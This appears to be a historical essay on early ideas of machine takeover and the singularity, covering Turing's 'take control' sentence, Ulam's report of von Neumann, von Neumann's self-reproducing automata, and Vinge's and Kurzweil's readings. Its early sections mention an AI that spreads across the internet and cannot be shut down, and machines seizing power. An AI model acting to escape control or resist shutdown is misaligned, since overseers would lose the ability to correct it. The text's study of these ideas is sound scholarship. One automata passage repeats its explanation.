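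The text reads more like irony with a point than mockery of alarm. Turing jokes mostly at the expense of people who think machines can't take control, and he tells those who fear it that he has no comfort to offer. But he has more than intellectuals in mind, since he describes machines outstripping "our feeble powers" and humbling us "as a species". We might have learned more from his tone of voice, but Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, reports in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that no recording of the broadcasts survives. Turing apparently didn't enjoy listening to himself. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her biography of him, his mother recalls that he refused to join her for the recording of the May talk and only "plucked up courage" to hear the repeat in July.

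### The sentence on its own

Writers on the dangers of AI now quote the "take control" sentence by itself. For example, Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports the nephew's argument that nobody will be able to shut down an AI that can spread itself across the internet. It then quotes Turing's sentence without the closing reference to *Erewhon*.

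That setting hides the fact that Turing was drawing out the consequences of an assumption he had made for the sake of argument, so he seems to be flatly predicting that machines will escape and seize power. His "therefore" refers back to machines that learn, never die and teach each other. Without *Erewhon*, readers also miss his only hint about how the machines would come to rule, and that route needs no escape or revolt. They also can't tell that Turing had given a talk in which he discussed turning off the power and thought that people might stay in charge.

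The article then quotes the last line of the 1950 paper, where Turing wrote that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs to be done. He meant the work of building the machines, and had just been discussing whether to start by teaching them chess or English. The line sounds like a call for precautions in the article because it follows a warning about AI.

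## What did von Neumann mean by a singularity, and by machines that build more complex machines?

Stanislaw Ulam wrote the sentence that people often have in mind when they credit John von Neumann with the first forecast of a technological singularity. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and the sentence appears in Ulam's memorial article, *John von Neumann* (1958), which draws on 25 years of friendship. On the fifth page, Ulam mentions a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and "changes in the mode of human life". He writes that these changes make it look as if we are nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its present form.

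Ulam doesn't date the conversation or say which of them thought of the word "singularity". He summarises the conversation without quotation marks, which he does use when quoting von Neumann in the sentence just before. As he reports it, the conversation was about technology and the way people live, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines.

In that earlier sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann on a different worry, that our civilisation might come to value abstract science less and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". If Ulam put the two sentences together because their ideas were related, the break may have been partly a change in what people care about.

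### An essential singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/*x* has one at *x* = 0, near which its magnitude grows without bound. Multiplying the function by *x* removes this singularity, but no power of *x* is enough to remove a more severe kind, called an essential singularity.

The standard example is e^(1/*x*), again at *x* = 0. At *x* = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at *x* = 0.01 it is a 44-digit number. But at *x* = −0.1 it is about 0.00005, and it shrinks towards zero as *x* approaches 0 from that side. If *x* can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close *x* stays to 0. So you can't use its values near 0 to predict a single value at 0.

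On the next page, Ulam says that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", another mathematical term. If you know a well-behaved function exactly on one short stretch, analytic continuation lets you work out its values further along. You can't continue the function through an essential singularity. With complex numbers you can sometimes continue it around the point, but there is no equivalent way around a singularity in history.

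Together, the two metaphors suggest that von Neumann's own method of forecasting would fail at the singularity. Ulam doesn't make this connection, and he may have meant "essential" only in its everyday sense, though he was a mathematician writing for mathematicians. He also reports that the method had failed without any singularity. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, and it didn't come.

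### What was accelerating

Von Neumann set out his views on accelerating technology in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine. As Jordan Ellenberg explained in The Free Press in 2025, it belonged to a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", whose other contributors included the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren. The other contributors were mostly optimistic about the future.

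In the essay, von Neumann says that the industrial revolution has always supplied cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and that each of these made the other two more effective. This is a feedback loop, though it runs through technology as a whole and people do the inventing. He expected it to continue. He thought that within a few decades energy might be as free as "the unmetered air", and people might deliberately change the climate, for example by spreading coloured matter on ice fields to melt them.

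Von Neumann thought the danger came from the earth's limited size. Faster technology had let people operate over larger areas in the same time, but it had not made most processes much shorter, because human reaction times and habits set their pace. For two centuries, room to expand had absorbed the tensions that progress created, but now the areas were approaching the size of the globe. A European country was already too small to survive a serious military defeat, and nuclear weapons would soon make every nation as vulnerable as one the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. Climate control could be worse, because any country's intervention might change the weather in the others.

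Von Neumann thought banning the dangerous technologies wouldn't work because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He wrote, "For progress there is no cure". He recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence, and took some comfort in knowing that humanity had come through similar tests before.

This essay is the best evidence we have for what the conversation with Ulam was about, although it is calmer. Von Neumann calls the progress "explosive" and expects a crisis whose outcome "nobody can say", but he also expects people to muddle through it. He gives machines no part in the inventing. He describes computers as equipment for calculation, planning and running factories, and he treats human reaction times as a fixed limit on the pace of events. Machines that could think and invent would remove that limit, which is a large part of why Good's explosion would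 be so fast.

In "Defense in Atomic War", a talk from about the same time, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or a thousandfold increase in ten years. He found this astounding, but offered it as an example of how complicated the weapons business had become.

### A machine that builds itself

Von Neumann's work on automata came much closer to Good's idea. Ulam describes this work elsewhere in the memorial article but doesn't link it to the singularity. Von Neumann presented the main idea at a symposium in September 1948, in his lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and developed it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the Illinois lectures for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

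Von Neumann started from the puzzle of how one machine could build a more capable one. Living things reproduce, and over time they have evolved from much simpler ancestors. Yet machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and any machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus instructions for using the description. By "complication" von Neumann meant a thing's "potentiality to do things", not how intricate it looks.

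To solve it, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. A version he described to friends in June 1948 had eight kinds of parts, including girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. The machine picks up parts as they bump into it and assembles them.

The machine's instructions are a chain of girders, on which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0. Von Neumann wrote φ(*X*) for the chain that describes a machine *X*. He preferred giving the machine a description to having it examine an original, because the parts of a real machine connect in all directions and are hard to keep track of, while a chain is easy to copy.

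The self-reproducing automaton has three components. The constructor, A, uses up a description φ(*X*) and builds *X*. The copier, B, turns one description into two. The controller, C, makes them work in the right order:

1. B makes two copies of φ(*X*).
2. A builds *X*, using up one copy.
3. C attaches the other copy to *X* and cuts the pair loose.

So far the machine can build anything you describe to it. Now give it a description of itself. In place of *X* we have A + B + C, and the result is

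(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The offspring has everything it needs to reproduce. (The parent has used up its own description, but Burks points out that if B makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one.)

Von Neumann avoided circularity by defining A, B and C to work for any *X* before choosing *X*. He also avoided an infinite regress by having the machine use the same chain twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need another inside it, and so on forever. Von Neumann noted in 1948 that the chain does roughly the job of a gene.

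### How the offspring gets more complex

The description can also include something the parent lacks. Let D be any other machine. Then, as von Neumann showed,

Von Neumann described how a machine could build one more complex than itself. His machine has three parts: A builds a machine from its description, B copies descriptions, and C controls A and B. If D is an additional machine and φ(X) is the description of X, the process is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D). The original machine reads a description of itself with D added, builds that larger machine, and gives it a copy of the description.

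The offspring has D and the parent doesn't, so a machine has built something more complex than itself. But the parent's instructions already contained the complete plan for D, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Von Neumann admitted that a description of a machine is as complex as the machine.

Suppose, for illustration, that A + B + C has 100 parts, D has 10, and describing each part of a machine takes two parts of chain. The parent and its description have 100 + 220 = 320 parts. The offspring and its description have 110 + 220 = 330. Every later generation also has 330, unless something changes the description.

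In von Neumann's scheme, random mutation can change a self-reproducing machine. If an accident alters part of A, B or C in the machine itself, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. If the accident alters the description of A, B or C, the machine can still build offspring, but they may be sterile. If it alters the description of D, the offspring contains a different machine, D′, and a description of D′, and passes both on, so the mutation is inherited. Damage to the parent's own D would not be inherited, because the parent builds its offspring from the description.

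Mutations like this could add complexity over generations, as they have in living things. Most would be harmful or useless, so improvement would also require a way to select the better variants. In an unfinished manuscript from 1952 and 1953, von Neumann asked whether machines that build machines could progress from simpler types to more complicated ones, and from less efficient to more efficient. He warned that an answer would have limited value until someone defined "efficiency" more clearly.

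### The critical size

In the fifth Illinois lecture, von Neumann concluded that complication has a "critical size". Machines below it can only build simpler machines, but above it the process of building, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He said he had no good estimate of the threshold, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts if the parts were simple. He made the same point more mildly in the published version of his 1948 lecture, writing that complication above a minimum level can become "self-supporting and even increasing".

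Von Neumann's automata are closer to Good's intelligence explosion than Turing's super-critical mind is, because they gain ability from one generation to the next. The phrase "each automaton" also suggests that the process continues. In Turing's version, ideas multiply but the mind gets no better at having them, just as neutrons in a chain reaction multiply without improving. Good used the phrase "critical size" too, but he couldn't have taken it from the printed Illinois lectures, which came out the year after his 1965 paper.

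But no machine in von Neumann's scheme works out a better design. The constructor follows whatever description it has, and making it more capable would not change that. Better designs have to come from a person who rewrites the description or from a lucky accident. In Good's argument, a better machine is a better designer, so each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Von Neumann's scheme has no such feedback, and he gives no reason to expect the process to be fast. He uses "explosive" for what can happen once machines are complex enough, whereas Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

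The missing piece could easily be added, because von Neumann allowed D to be any automaton, including one that studies the description and improves it, even the part that describes D. Each generation would then design the next, and if each was better at designing than the last, Good's process would begin. Von Neumann doesn't suggest this use for D.

Von Neumann's purpose may have been closer to Good's than his scheme was. Taylor and Dorin argue in *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of their history, that he wanted to use self-reproduction and evolution to produce machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. This is plausible, because he spent so much of his time on such problems, but the page they cite for it is only about whether evolution towards more complicated and efficient machines is possible.

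Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had joined the discussion of the 1948 lecture, came a step closer in 1952. He retold von Neumann's proposal and added that such a machine, being "inherently capable of learning", could make other machines "better adapted to its environment". The improvement would come from what the parent had learned rather than from accidents. McCulloch doesn't explain how the lessons would get into the description, as they must if the offspring are to inherit them. His machines also get better at coping with their surroundings, which needn't make them better at designing machines. A well-adapted machine in a stable environment might have nothing left to improve.

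### How the sentence became von Neumann's

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did the most to connect Ulam's sentence with Good's argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Progress would then speed up, partly because the new minds would create even more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He called this event the Singularity.

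Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence in full and says that Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann. He says von Neumann seems to be "thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", and credits Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway". Von Neumann's 1955 essay supports Vinge's reading of him. Vinge says that without superhuman minds we would get a glut of technical riches that we never properly absorbed, and von Neumann worried in the essay that the world had run out of room to absorb progress. Vinge goes too far only in saying that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", since the word may have been Ulam's.

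The inventor Ray Kurzweil is less careful in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He writes that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" the sentence and prints it in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words. He replaces "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis, which leaves technology as the only subject. An epigraph by another writer, just above the quotation, is about an intelligence that "launches itself into recursive self-improvement", so readers already have that idea in mind when they reach it.

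Kurzweil then finds two observations in it, that human progress is exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, and that exponential growth looks negligible at first and later turns explosive. Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits many kinds of growth. It doesn't fit exponential growth especially well, because an exponential curve has no singularity. A quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. To reach infinity by a definite date, it would have to grow faster than exponentially, as with 1/(*T* − *t*), which grows without bound as the time *t* approaches *T*. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates will stay finite "from a strictly mathematical perspective" and says the changes will only appear to rupture history. This is closer to Ulam, who had also written of an appearance.

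In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Robert Smith points out that a *Forbes* article attributed the sentence to von Neumann and dated it 1958, the year after he died.
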